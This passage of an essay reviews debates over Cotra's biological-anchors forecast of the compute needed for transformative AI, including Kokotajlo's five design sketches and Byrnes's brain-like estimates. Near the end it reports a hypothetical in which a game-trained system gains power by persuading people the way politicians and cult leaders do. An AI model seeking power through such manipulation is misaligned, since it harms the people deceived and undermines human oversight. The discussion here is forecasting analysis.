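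Kokotajlo mainly argues that the brain's being complicated, efficient and poorly understood doesn't show that AI is far off, because evolution would have made it so in any case. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and be hard to get through a birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances. Natural selection therefore favored intricate ways of saving neurons and experience, even if a crude network ten times the size would do the same job. Anyone who points to a feature of the brain as an obstacle has to show both that transformative AI needs it and that researchers won't find it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training.

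Kokotajlo's test case is data efficiency. If an AI needed far more experience than a person to master running a company, the world might change before it succeeded. He thinks this could become a good argument but wasn't convinced by it. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about the energy efficiency of birds, which aeroplanes never needed to match.

That example also partly reconciles his view with Yudkowsky's. Comparison with birds worked for power-to-weight but would have failed for energy efficiency, so its usefulness depends on choosing the right quantity, and in 1895 that choice was much less obvious than it looks now. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and wants to see other cases in which engineers imitated something in nature.

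He also left open how to measure the AI equivalent of engine parity, a network as big as a brain trained for a human lifetime. Trinity Large's training run used 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a lifetime of brain computation on Cotra's figures, so by training compute the "few years" of working out details have begun. But the model has hundreds of times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, so by network size they haven't.

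### If the algorithm were like the brain's

Cotra gives the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like approaches to AI, argued in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) that it would deserve far more if human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is quite unlike deep learning, that people could understand, and that somebody eventually works out. Byrnes doesn't entirely believe these assumptions, but he thinks they undo most of Cotra's reasons for the low weight.

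Her scaling laws come from deep learning, and a different algorithm would have different ones. No company has built such a system yet, but that doesn't count against the anchor either, because nobody has discovered the algorithm the system would need.

Byrnes then disputes the factor of 1,000 that Cotra applied to the lifetime figure. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need. At the chip efficiency Byrnes assumed, that much computation takes about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's consumption. Multiplying by 1,000 because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones would raise this to 200 megawatts and count the same inefficiency twice. Byrnes expects the factor to be well below 1. For example, thirty neurons may form a circuit that only produces a steady rhythm, and a programmer who understood it could write one line with a sine function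 instead of simulating them.

Byrnes's argument is persuasive about running a brain-like system, but for training it depends on his assumptions. Cotra's factor was partly meant to cover the extra experience that neural networks need, and converting neurons to FLOP doesn't remove that need. The need disappears only if the new algorithm learns as quickly as a child, which Byrnes assumes. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he notes that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than an extrapolation from language models would suggest, and says he has no great explanation for it.

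Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning more than about 25% likely, that developers could go from understanding the algorithm to training transformative AI in under ten years, with training runs costing less than $10 million. His scenario has no starting date. The computation is already cheap, so the date depends on when somebody discovers the algorithm, which cannot be predicted from trends in chips or spending.

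David Schneider-Joseph found a different fault in the efficiency factors, which Cotra needed to tie her figure to the algorithms of 2020. As quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten, Schneider-Joseph observed that most of the comparisons behind these factors, such as kidneys with dialysis machines, had little to do with machine learning and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

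If algorithms improve threefold a year, treating the requirement as a figure for 2000 instead of 2020 lowers the 2020 requirement by a factor of about 3 billion. At Cotra's slower rate, the factor would be 100 to 1,000. In her defence, the comparison of AlphaStar with a bee did involve a recent system, and the rule for how much data a network needs came from experiments of about 2020. The objection therefore applies mainly to the size of the model. But size affects both the compute needed for each data point and the number of data points, so an error in size affects every neural-network anchor.

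### The cost of rerunning evolution

Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP for evolution covers only the animals' nervous systems. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the world the animals lived in, as Nuño Sempere pointed out in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*. Cotra assumed that simulating an environment takes little compute compared with simulating brains. That is true for a language model, whose environment is stored text. One commenter on Sempere's post thought this assumption was much harder to justify for evolution, and found neither side's argument detailed enough to settle the matter.

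Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates of the missing compute, which is what it would take to simulate the environment. Sempere's figures run from 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible beside Cotra's 10^41. Another critic estimated 10^60 for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Ege Erdil took the energy that the Earth has received from the sun, converted it to computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency, and got 10^45. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated that calculation with the efficiency of a human brain and got 6 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. This is a sensible limit on how much organisms could have computed, but a poor guide to the compute needed to simulate their environment.

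Sempere's figures look like a minimum. Spread over 10^16 seconds, the larger one comes to 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 4% of one H100 chip's capacity, for a world containing 10^21 animals. Simulating the body of one of Cotra's worms and the mud around it would very probably take more than the 10^4 FLOP/s she assigns to its brain. If each worm's surroundings took 10^7 FLOP/s, the total would be 10^44 FLOP.

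Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence might evolve, and gave up. They also noticed that this approach relies on what people imagine evolution might take rather than what it actually took.

This has little effect on Cotra's median, because the evolution anchor has only 10% of the weight, but it is a bigger problem for using the anchor as an upper bound. According to a comment on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, Cotra left the figure undiscounted because she saw it as a soft upper limit. Karnofsky's view of 2100 also relies partly on developers being able to afford that much compute.

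Jennifer Lin argued in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) that no amount of computation may be enough. To rerun evolution, researchers would first have to specify which designs to search through. Too narrow a range might leave out whatever makes brains intelligent, and a search through too broad a range might never find it. Lin also questioned whether existing architectures would scale to AGI. Training may never find a solution even if the network can represent it. Her detailed example concerned simple feedforward networks, which have no working memory, and she acknowledged that it doesn't carry over directly to other architectures.

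In the discussion below the review, a reader suggested that the dispute came down to the prior probability that brains contain a "special sauce" outside the reach of current algorithms and of any search that researchers could set up. The reader put it at 5% at most, Cotra at about 10% and Lin at about 50%, and Lin agreed with this description. This prior affects the estimate more than most of the biology does. Cotra's mixture has roughly half its probability below 10^35 FLOP. Raising the share for "none of these" from 10% to 50%, and shrinking everything else in proportion, would reduce the probability below 10^35 FLOP to about 28%. The success of scaling since 2022 makes 50% harder to defend, although nobody has scaled a model far enough to show that the true figure is close to zero.

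### Testing horizon length

Language models now provide some evidence about horizon length, Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. In next-word prediction, a model gets a training signal from every token, so the horizon is a fraction of a subjective second. Models trained mostly this way now complete software tasks that take people hours, and often a day or more.

Models could not have learned to do long tasks if learning a day's work required one training signal per day of work. At the median of the medium-horizon anchor, 8.8 hours, a model reads roughly 150,000 tokens for each data point. The 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3-4B contain only about 240 million stretches of that length, far fewer than the 1.7 trillion data points that Cotra's formula gives for a network the size of GPT-3, with K at 1,700 and an exponent of 0.8. What models learned from short signals evidently carried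 over to long tasks, which is one of the shortcuts she thought possible. Reinforcement learning complicates this, since a model may work for a long time before it receives a score, but it builds on a model that has already learned most of what it knows one token at a time.

This counts against the long-horizon anchor and the genome anchor, which also assumes a long horizon. Cotra gives the two a combined weight of one quarter. Dropping both would leave the median within the medium-horizon anchor's range, so the forecast depends more on how much weight should move from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon anchor, whose median is more than three orders of magnitude lower. The evidence favours moving a good deal of the medium-horizon anchor's weight.

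Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in his 2026 review because he equates horizon length with time horizon, the task length that the testing organisation METR measures. He reads Cotra's anchors as statements about how far ahead an AGI must plan. Models can already do tasks that take people seconds, yet they are not AGI, so he considers the "seconds" anchor ruled out.

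The short-horizon anchor is the claim that a brain-sized network would be transformative if it learned from signals seconds or minutes apart. Nobody has trained such a network. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020 if algorithms have improved threefold a year, and 5 × 10^30 if they have improved sixfold. Both are below the anchor's median of 10^31, though the second is close enough to rule out the lower part of its range. The long tasks that models now complete are evidence for this anchor.

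Alexander has a better argument against horizons of years. He suggests that many employees of AI laboratories probably stay for less than a year, so people can evidently do valuable research by working in succession for months each. The argument applies to either kind of horizon, because a project that divides into shorter pieces also offers shorter training signals.

Cotra's case for long horizons, however, rested mainly on how quickly a transformative model would have to learn an unfamiliar job, rather than on how long its tasks would be. A model can finish a day's programming because it was trained on an enormous amount of programming. Measurements of task length don't show whether it could become competent after three months in a field with almost no written record.

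## Estimates from concrete system designs

A forecaster can also start with an amount of compute and ask what could be built with it. Biological anchors instead fix a technology, such as a network the size of a brain, and estimate how much compute it would require. This assumes that the technology would be a sensible use of that much compute. Someone with enough compute to train Cotra's model might be able to build something better with it, or get the same effect with less, and this is easier to notice when starting from a fixed amount of compute.

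The main example is Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), a post written as part of an investigation for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. It sketches five systems that engineers might have built with 10^35 FLOP and the ideas of 2020, and discusses how likely it is that they would have led to something transformative.

### A trillion times more compute

In the post's scenario, a "Compute Fairy" visits in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. The deep-learning boom then goes ahead with 12 more orders of magnitude of compute. DeepMind and OpenAI use 10^35 FLOP each on AlphaStar and GPT-3, instead of the roughly 10^23 they actually used. Ordinary academic projects go from about 10^20 to 10^32 FLOP. Three trillion H100 chips would need about a year to perform 10^35 FLOP.

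The argument does not assume that anyone will soon have 12 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute. One reader calculated that 10^35 FLOP would use nearly three times the world's 2022 electricity output even on a computer at the thermodynamic limit, if each operation erased a million bits. When a post called *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* took the argument to depend on somebody obtaining the 12 OOMs soon, Kokotajlo replied that it works within Cotra's framework and concerns only the compute required with 2020 knowledge. Better algorithms can also supply many of the 12 OOMs.

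Kokotajlo chose 12 extra OOMs partly out of caution. He thought six would have made much the same point, though three would not, but he didn't want the post to resemble a list of ideas for building AGI soon.

### Larger versions of AlphaStar and GPT-3

The first design, OmegaStar, is a much larger AlphaStar. The original had about 10^8 parameters, a tenth as many as a honeybee has synapses. OmegaStar has ten million times more, or 10^15, which makes it about the size of a human brain. With the same amount of experience, training compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so learning one game as well as AlphaStar learned StarCraft would take

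10^23 × 10^7 = 10^30 FLOP.

Kokotajlo treats this as a maximum because larger models tend to need less experience to reach a given level. He is sure of that for transformers but less sure for whatever architecture AlphaStar used. Some people he talked to worried that very large reinforcement-learning models might do worse.

Besides StarCraft, OmegaStar plays all of the roughly 30,000 games sold on the online store Steam, switching between them so that it doesn't forget the earlier ones. The hope is that it picks up general skills instead of 30,000 separate ones. At 10^30 FLOP per game, this takes 30,000 × 10^30 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The post gives 10^34, "a mere 10% of our budget", but the correct share is 30%.

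Kokotajlo uses some of the other 7 × 10^34 FLOP to train OmegaStar to predict the next word across the whole internet, and to guess hidden pieces of images and later parts of videos. The blogger Gwern Branwen had estimated that a brain-sized transformer would need only 10^30 FLOP to predict words as well as people do. Lukas Finnveden, who read a draft, found that extrapolation odd and thought 10^27 might be enough on some benchmarks. Either figure is a tiny fraction of the compute available. Finally, OmegaStar chats and plays online with billions of people, with the aim of keeping them engaged.

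Cotra's formula gives a rough check on whether this is enough experience. AlphaStar had the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, so 30,000 games at that rate come to 12 billion years, or 3.8 × 10^17 seconds. With the constants used earlier (K of 1,700 and an exponent of 0.8), a network with 10^15 parameters needs 1.7 × 10^15 data points, which allows about 220 seconds of play for each. OmegaStar's training is therefore long enough if it gets a useful signal about every four minutes, slightly less than the five to ten minutes Cotra gave as the horizon for StarCraft. Using the entire 10^35 on games would raise this to about twelve minutes. The budget therefore fits Cotra's short-horizon anchor, but OmegaStar would be badly undertrained if a transformative system has to learn from signals hours or days apart.

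The second design, Amp(GPT-7), starts with a transformer that has 10^17 parameters and trains on 10^17 data points of text, audio and video. That is about 570,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and 330,000 times as much data. The 6ND rule gives

6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^34 FLOP,

where the post again has 10^34. Training therefore takes most of the budget rather than a tenth of it. Kokotajlo expected the result to be far better than people at every task in the GPT-3 paper, since the trends in that paper pointed to near-perfect scores after about four more OOMs of parameters and of training time.

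"Amp" stands for amplification, which means combining many calls to the model to do something that one call can't. The public first writes a large library of functions for GPT-7. One breaks a vague question into concrete ones, another scores a text for accuracy, and others search the web or train a new copy of the model on chosen data. Further functions combine these, such as a fact-checker that splits an article into paragraphs, pulls out the factual claims, writes a search query for each and compares the results with the claim. GPT-7 then trains on the library until it can choose functions and write new ones on its own. The largest such "bureaucracy" would run continually as an agent, taking in data, leaving notes for itself and making plans, with its goals written in a text file.

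Nobody knows how to organise such a thing well, so the post leaves that to artificial evolution. It makes 50,000 different bureaucracies, runs each for 10^8 calls, keeps and varies the best, and repeats this for 50,000 generations. At one call per subjective second, each run lasts about three subjective years. Kokotajlo counts 6 FLOP per parameter per call:

50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 × 6 × 10^17 = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP.

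By this estimate, the search alone would exceed the budget. A reader pointed out that the factor of 6 is for training and that the factor for running a model is only 2, and Kokotajlo accepted the correction. The search then takes 5 × 10^34 FLOP, and training brings the total to 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP, which is close enough to the budget.

But the same reader noticed that the calculation assumes only one token per call. A function that reads a web page and writes an answer needs a thousand or more, and at a thousand the search would take 5 × 10^37 FLOP, 500 times the whole budget. To fit it into the 4 × 10^34 left after training, the population and the number of generations would each have to shrink from 50,000 to about 1,400. The search would need less compute if the three subjective years were kept fixed instead. A person reads three or four words a second, or roughly five tokens, so the search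 would take 2.5 × 10^35 FLOP, and 20,000 systems over 20,000 generations would fit. Either size might be more than enough, but there is no way to tell from the post how many generations the search needs.

### Searching for what is missing

Some people suspect that brains contain something that current networks would lack at any size. The Crystal Nights design is meant to find it by repeating evolution. Programmers build a planet-sized virtual world with reasonably realistic physics and fill it with simple creatures with a wide variety of bodies and minds. Each creature has a virtual genome made of code modules, which it can exchange through sexual reproduction. The program runs for up to a billion simulated years.

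Cotra's figure for evolution is 10^41 FLOP, so this search has to use a millionth of that compute. Kokotajlo also mentions an older range from Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP, which would require a reduction by a factor of between 10^3 and 10^16.

He suggests many ways to save compute. The programmers could begin with large-brained land animals, which he guesses would save one or two OOMs. They could reduce the energy that big brains need, remove the birth canal as a limit on brain size, and let animals respawn after dying or pass parts of their trained networks to their young. They could also raise the mutation rate, stop wasteful contests such as the one over antler size, and rescue species whose evolution gets stuck. Above all, they could select for intelligence directly, for example by scattering monoliths that dispense food to animals that solve puzzles. Selective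 breeding turned wolves into dogs much faster than unaided evolution would have. Still, he estimates the savings only for starting with large-brained animals, so the other four or five OOMs rest on a general impression that evolution is wasteful.

An evolutionary search using 10^35 FLOP looks less hopeless when the compute is counted in lives. Suppose the search starts with apes whose brains take a third as much computation as a human's, and each lives for ten years. One life then takes about 10^23 FLOP, the same as training AlphaStar, so 10^35 FLOP is enough for a trillion lives, or a million animals in each of a million generations. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split only about 300,000 generations ago. But nobody in 2020 could have specified an ape's brain to start from, and a search that starts with something simpler has further to go. The estimate also leaves out the compute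 needed to simulate the world, which was already a problem for Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP. Kokotajlo answers that the physics need not be accurate, and that the programmers could redesign it to be easy to compute and more likely to produce intelligent life.

Neuromorph searches among simulated brains instead. It uses the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, which takes about 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron. With 86 billion neurons, a human brain comes to roughly 10^17 FLOP/s, and a simulated year to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Kokotajlo rounds the year up to 10^25. (Carlsmith later told him that more detailed models exist, and these would presumably cost more.)

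Brain scans in 2020 weren't detailed enough to copy anyone's brain, so the engineers would build a simulation that resembles a scan as closely as possible, fill the gaps with random but biologically plausible details, and run it for a simulated year. The first attempt would probably produce gibberish. They would then vary the wiring, the starting conditions and the rules by which neurons change, and run 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations. These 10^10 simulated years would take 10^35 FLOP with the post's rounding, or 3 × 10^34 without it.

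Running a brain for one year reveals little about its scientific ability, just as it is hard to tell whether a human one-year-old will make a good scientist. The same compute budget could instead run each brain for twenty years, with 40,000 brains in each of 40,000 generations.

Kokotajlo argues that the space to search can't be enormous, because the human genome is too small to specify much about how individual neurons connect. He doesn't expect the result to be the scanned person, or even especially human. He thinks Neuromorph is the least likely of the five designs to work, but still gives it more than a 50% chance.

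A former neuroscientist who commented on the post was quite confident that 12 more OOMs would be enough for the Blue Brain Project, a real effort to simulate brain tissue in detail. They also thought that Nengo, a simulator that reproduces what brain circuits do but ignores much of their biology, might need far less. In *What more compute does for brain-like models* (2022), the commenter conceded that these were vague guesses and set out to base them on recent benchmarks.

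### Engineering by simulation

Unlike the other designs, Skunkworks needn't involve anything like a mind. Engineers already test designs in simulation before building them, as SpaceX did with its Raptor rocket engine, and sometimes a program can invent the design as well. One program designed a pair of antennas for a NASA spacecraft by generating shapes, simulating them and altering the best. Kokotajlo reports a measured efficiency of 38% for two antennas that a contractor had designed by conventional methods, and 93% for two evolved this way. The evolved antenna also took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one.

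Skunkworks does the same for engineering in general. It spends a million times more compute on each simulation, tries 1,000 variants of a design and repeats this for 1,000 rounds:

10^6 × 10^3 × 10^3 = 10^12.

That is the full trillion-fold increase in compute. The post gives no absolute figure, but any simulation that takes up to 10^23 FLOP today would fit within 10^35 FLOP after that increase.

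In a three-dimensional fluid simulation, a million times more compute makes the grid only about 32 times finer in each direction. Halving the grid spacing gives eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, so it takes sixteen times as much compute. How much the finer grid helps depends on the problem, and where engineers already have a good simulation, the thousand rounds of redesign may help more.

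Kokotajlo isn't sure that Skunkworks would be a big deal. He suggests that it might help design nanomachines, given how well DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. He also suggests that it might make weapons of mass destruction easier for small states and private groups to build. A copy of OmegaStar that had practised engineering as one of its games might also search more cleverly than blind variation would. Without OmegaStar, Skunkworks would do none of the other work of a scientist, so it could count as TAI only under the last of Karnofsky's three descriptions, as a technology that drives the transition itself.

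People might also try designs other than these five. In the comments, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger proposed using the compute to find better learning algorithms. Features that networks learn have outperformed hand-designed ones, and he expected that learned learning algorithms would eventually do the same. He thought there was only about a 15% chance that current methods were already close to the best possible.

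### From the designs to a probability

Kokotajlo then asks how likely TAI would be to appear in the scenario by the end of 2020. He uses the answer as his probability that training TAI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^35 FLOP or less. His answer is 90%. His inside view, which makes no allowance for other people's judgement or for things he hasn't thought of, is 99%, because he can't describe a reasonably plausible way for all five designs and everything else to fail. The most plausible failure he can imagine is that TAI needs some special mental structure that only a blind search even larger than Crystal Nights could find.

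One can be highly confident in the scenario without being highly confident in any one design. If the five were independent, a 37% chance for each would give a 90% chance that at least one works. But they aren't independent, because OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both rely on networks continuing to improve as they grow, and Crystal Nights and Neuromorph both rely on selection producing a mind in a reasonable number of generations. The individual chances therefore have to be higher than 37% for the total to reach 90%. Kokotajlo thinks they are, and that each design is likely to produce something transformative within five years.

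The scenario is also slightly more generous than the requirement it represents. Researchers would have five years of experiments at a trillion times the usual scale, and it would be strange if they didn't improve on the algorithms of 2020. Skunkworks could also transform the world without anyone training a transformative model. The probability for the requirement should therefore be slightly lower than for the scenario, though the post treats them as equal.

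Cotra's distribution has its median at about 10^35, so her answer would be about 50%. Kokotajlo estimated this by measuring her chart with a ruler, and would be surprised to be off by more than five percentage points. A forecaster can raise the 50% to 90% by multiplying all the probability below 10^35 by 1.8 and dividing the rest by five. The new median requirement is lower, at the point where Cotra's original cumulative probability was 28%. Using the same procedure to raise the answer to 80% would make her median date about ten years earlier.

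This leaves a sudden drop in probability at 10^35, which Kokotajlo calls "obviously silly". Someone who is 90% sure that 10^35 is enough should also think that somewhat less would probably be enough, so the distribution should start falling earlier. Asking how likely each of several amounts of compute is to be enough gives a better picture of the whole distribution. He suggests 10^29, at which he expected a scaled-up GPT to predict text better than people, and 10^41, which would be enough to rerun evolution without shortcuts.

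Carlsmith's probability is 25% for six extra OOMs of compute and 65% for twelve (10^35 FLOP). Linear interpolation puts his median at just under ten extra OOMs, or around 10^33 FLOP. That is well below Cotra's median, even though his answer for the larger budget is much closer to hers than to Kokotajlo's. Nearly everyone who answered a poll under the post agreed with Kokotajlo. He had expected many answers between 10% and 50%, and later found a few people below 80% by talking to them. The poll's respondents are not a random sample, so Carlsmith's numbers are more useful.

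### Figures borrowed from the brain

The designs aren't as independent of biology as the method might suggest.

| Design | Calculation | Total FLOP | What comes from biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | 10^30 per game × 30,000 games | 3 × 10^34 | Number of parameters |
| Amp(GPT-7) | 6 × 10^34 for training, 5 × 10^34 for the search | 1.1 × 10^35, at one token per call | Only the "subjective years" of each run |
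| Crystal Nights | 10^41 ÷ 10^6 | 10^35 | The figure of 10^41 |
| Skunkworks | 10^12 × the cost of an ordinary simulation | Up to 10^35 | Nothing |
| Neuromorph | 3 × 10^24 per brain-year × 10^10 | 3 × 10^34 | Number of neurons and the computation each performs |

OmegaStar has 10^15 parameters only because the brain has up to 10^15 synapses. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, so a network a tenth the size could play ten times as many games with the same compute. Crystal Nights applies a discount to the evolution anchor. Neuromorph uses about a hundred times Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s because it simulates neurons, whereas his figure is for doing the same job by any method.

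So a critic who rejects all comparisons with biology can still accept Amp(GPT-7) and Skunkworks, but has less reason to think that the other three designs use the right amount of compute. Still, the designs depend less on figures from the brain than Cotra's report does. She needs those figures to estimate how much compute is enough, while in OmegaStar the brain only suggests a size for the network, and the case for expecting something powerful also draws on what AlphaStar had already done.

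### A brain-like design on one graphics card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes also starts from a particular kind of system, although nobody yet knows how to build it. He supposes that researchers have discovered how the brain learns, turned this into a program and spent about three years making it efficient. He then asks what hardware could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He thinks there is a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC bought in 2033 could run it at no less than a fifth of human speed.

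Byrnes derives this estimate from Carlsmith's synapse count, using the lower numbers. With 10^14 synapses each passing 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and 1 FLOP per signal, the brain performs 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes would be comfortable dividing the brain's figure by perhaps another 100, because a program needn't imitate neurons. He admits that he offers no justification for that factor, and treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound.

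His best illustration of the principle is the Super Nintendo, a video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to get a perfectly faithful emulator to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, yet in the 1990s looser emulators had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs. Neuromorph's 10^17 FLOP/s is also about a thousand times Byrnes's figure, for much the same reason.

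The match with the graphics card is uncertain. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that an RTX 4090 reaches 10^14 FLOP/s only when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers. Signals in the brain are sparse, since most synapses are silent at any moment, and a graphics card handles scattered operations much less efficiently. The loss could easily exceed the small margin between the card's speed and 10^14 FLOP/s, and Byrnes would then need some of his unexplained factor of a hundred to make up the difference.

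Memory could also be a limit. Byrnes estimates that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which is what a person would accumulate by retaining 100 bits a second for 25 years. This is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, and the card could read all of it a hundred times a second. In 2024 he raised the estimate to as much as 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. At 100 gigabytes, the information would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed, and the card could read it only ten times a second. He still kept his headline probabilities.

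Other people's figures are much higher. The median estimate from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AGI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s to match a human five years after AGI is first demonstrated, which is three and a half OOMs above Byrnes's bound. Byrnes suspects some forecasters were imagining an enormous language model, which might pass the site's test by brute force without being able to do science as von Neumann did. Jacob Cannell, who also expects brain-like AGI, thinks training would take around 1,000 graphics cards because of the memory it needs.

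Byrnes bases his estimate of training compute on how long people take to grow up. Raising a competent engineer takes about 20 years, so training should take about 20 times as much compute as running the finished system for a year. At 10^14 FLOP/s, that comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. His later *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) gives a similar figure, at least a thousand times less than the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used for GPT-4, or at most about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. One RTX 4090 at full speed would need more than seven years to do that much computation. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s instead, which could finish in a little over three weeks.

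Both numbers fall below 10^23 FLOP, where Cotra's distribution has no probability. They are still compatible with her estimate, because she estimates the requirement for 2020 algorithms and he estimates it for an algorithm that nobody has found yet. In 2025 he guessed that the new approach would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years".

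## What a design sketch can and cannot show

To show that the training requirement is at most 10^35 FLOP, a forecaster needs only one transformative system that engineers could train with that much compute. The forecaster doesn't have to know in advance which design will work, and the bound still holds if other designs fail. This makes an upper bound much easier to defend than an estimate. An extra design adds less support if it would fail for the same reasons as the others.

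### Five designs at 50% each

Suppose five designs each have a 50% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one works is about 97%. If they all work or all fail together, that chance is 50%, the same as for a single design.

Real designs fall somewhere in between. Suppose all five rely on one assumption, such as that networks keep improving as they grow, and that this has a 70% chance of being true. If it is false, every design fails. If it is true, each works with a probability of 71%, independently of the others, which still gives each a 50% chance overall. At least one then works with a probability of

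0.7 × (1 − 0.29^5) ≈ 0.70.

Two designs would give 64%, and five hundred would give only 70%, so after the first few designs, the only question left is whether the assumption they share is true.

Kokotajlo's later accounting shows the same pattern. After talking to people who disagreed with him, he lowered his answer from 90% to 80%. He gave about a 15% chance that the designs that depend on scaling trends would all fail, and a 30% chance that the rest would, which leaves a 95% chance that at least one works. He then subtracted ten points in case long training horizons are unavoidable for every kind of learning, so that 10^35 FLOP would produce only "some really cool chatbots", and another five for things he hadn't thought of. By his own figures, a sixth design of the same sort could add at most five of the twenty points between his answer and 100%.

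Carlsmith handled the overlap differently. He took the designs in turn, each time assuming that the earlier ones had failed. His target was also slightly different, namely AI with advanced abilities that makes plans and understands its strategic situation. He gave 35% to something like GPT-7. If that failed, he would be more pessimistic about large networks in general, so he gave only 40% of the remaining 65% to OmegaStar and other training with longer horizons, which adds 26 percentage points. He gave everything else 10% of what was left, or about 4 points, for a total of 65%. He gave Neuromorph almost no separate probability, because he expected the brain scans of 2020 to add nothing useful and thought the project would succeed only if other neural networks did. This seems better than giving each design its own probability, since the forecaster has to consider what one failure would imply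 about the next design.

### From a big system to a transformative one

All these probabilities concern whether a design would be transformative, not just whether it could be built. In *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret all found the designs worrying and agreed that they justify moving some probability from above 10^35 FLOP to below it. But they thought Kokotajlo had left too much of the argument in his references, so each design tended to read as a claim that a known technique would become transformative with a bigger model and all the data in existence.

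Another reviewer was harsher, complaining that the designs describe their inputs but leave readers to imagine the results. The reviewer reduced Skunkworks to the claim that more compute would presumably be useful for engineering simulations. The reviewer also calculated that GPT-3's training budget would have covered a small version of the Amp search, with about 1,600 bureaucracies, 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls per run. Kokotajlo offers no way to tell whether that search is too small, so readers also can't tell whether 50,000 generations would be enough.

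Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued much more for the designs, but the post was already long, and he had hoped that readers would reply with reasons why a particular design would fail. He was also reluctant to argue forcefully that the sketches would succeed, out of the same caution that had helped him settle on 12 OOMs. He later outlined an argument that measured trends, extended to models of this size, already imply impressive abilities, and that larger models had also been gaining new abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples. He admitted that he had never spelled this out even to his own satisfaction.

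One commenter asked how a game player or a text predictor would transform anything. Kokotajlo answered that OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) would be able to plan and understand their own situation, and that once people deployed them widely, they could automate a significant part of the economy and speed up AI research. The commenter didn't exactly disagree, but struggled to describe how OmegaStar would do any of this. Kokotajlo suggested listing the skills it would need, then asking whether its training rewards them and whether the network is big enough and trains for long enough to learn them.

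OmegaStar's games reward planning, and its task of keeping billions of people engaged rewards persuasion, but nothing in its training directly rewards designing an experiment or spotting an error in a chemistry paper. Predicting the text of the internet would teach it some of what it needs, but its ability to do a scientist's work would depend heavily on skills carrying over from games and text. The case for Amp(GPT-7) is stronger, because people could write functions for research tasks and select for bureaucracies that do them well. Both designs still need a big enough network and long enough training. Cotra tried to settle how much is enough using the brain's size and the horizon length, while Kokotajlo addresses the same questions more informally.

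A commenter on the review returned to the point about training length, noting that winning StarCraft takes thousands of actions, whereas winning a war might take billions, with far more to perceive at each step. The commenter thought that correcting for both differences would add several orders of magnitude and bring OmegaStar's compute requirement closer to Cotra's figures. Kokotajlo expected the system to learn much of the long-range planning as a by-product of practice on many shorter games. He added that it wouldn't need to control robots, because it could gain power by persuading people, as politicians and cult leaders do. The commenter thought Kokotajlo's argument depended mostly on the points about robots and persuasion. Those points also change which kind of system is being estimated, since one that is superhumanly persuasive but useless in a laboratory could be very dangerous without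 doing the work that Karnofsky's definition mostly describes.

### What the sketches leave out

The Compute Fairy originally supplied only speed. Kokotajlo added matching memory and bandwidth after readers pointed out that some designs would need them. The reviewers wanted at least a rough estimate of how much of each. Without one, the bound is 10^35 FLOP plus an unspecified amount of memory and bandwidth.

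A faster computer doesn't supply the data needed for training. GPT-7 trains on 10^17 data points, about 2,800 times as many as the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3-4B, and most of them would have to come from audio and video. OmegaStar has 30,000 ready-made games, but no equivalent library of simulated companies or laboratories. When training needs people to talk to the model or judge its work, they respond at human speed however fast the computer is.

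Kokotajlo preferred to treat such shortages as delays of a couple of years that don't change the compute requirement. That seems right for a shortage of factories or electricity, but a developer who can't get 10^17 data points has to train a different system, which may require more compute.

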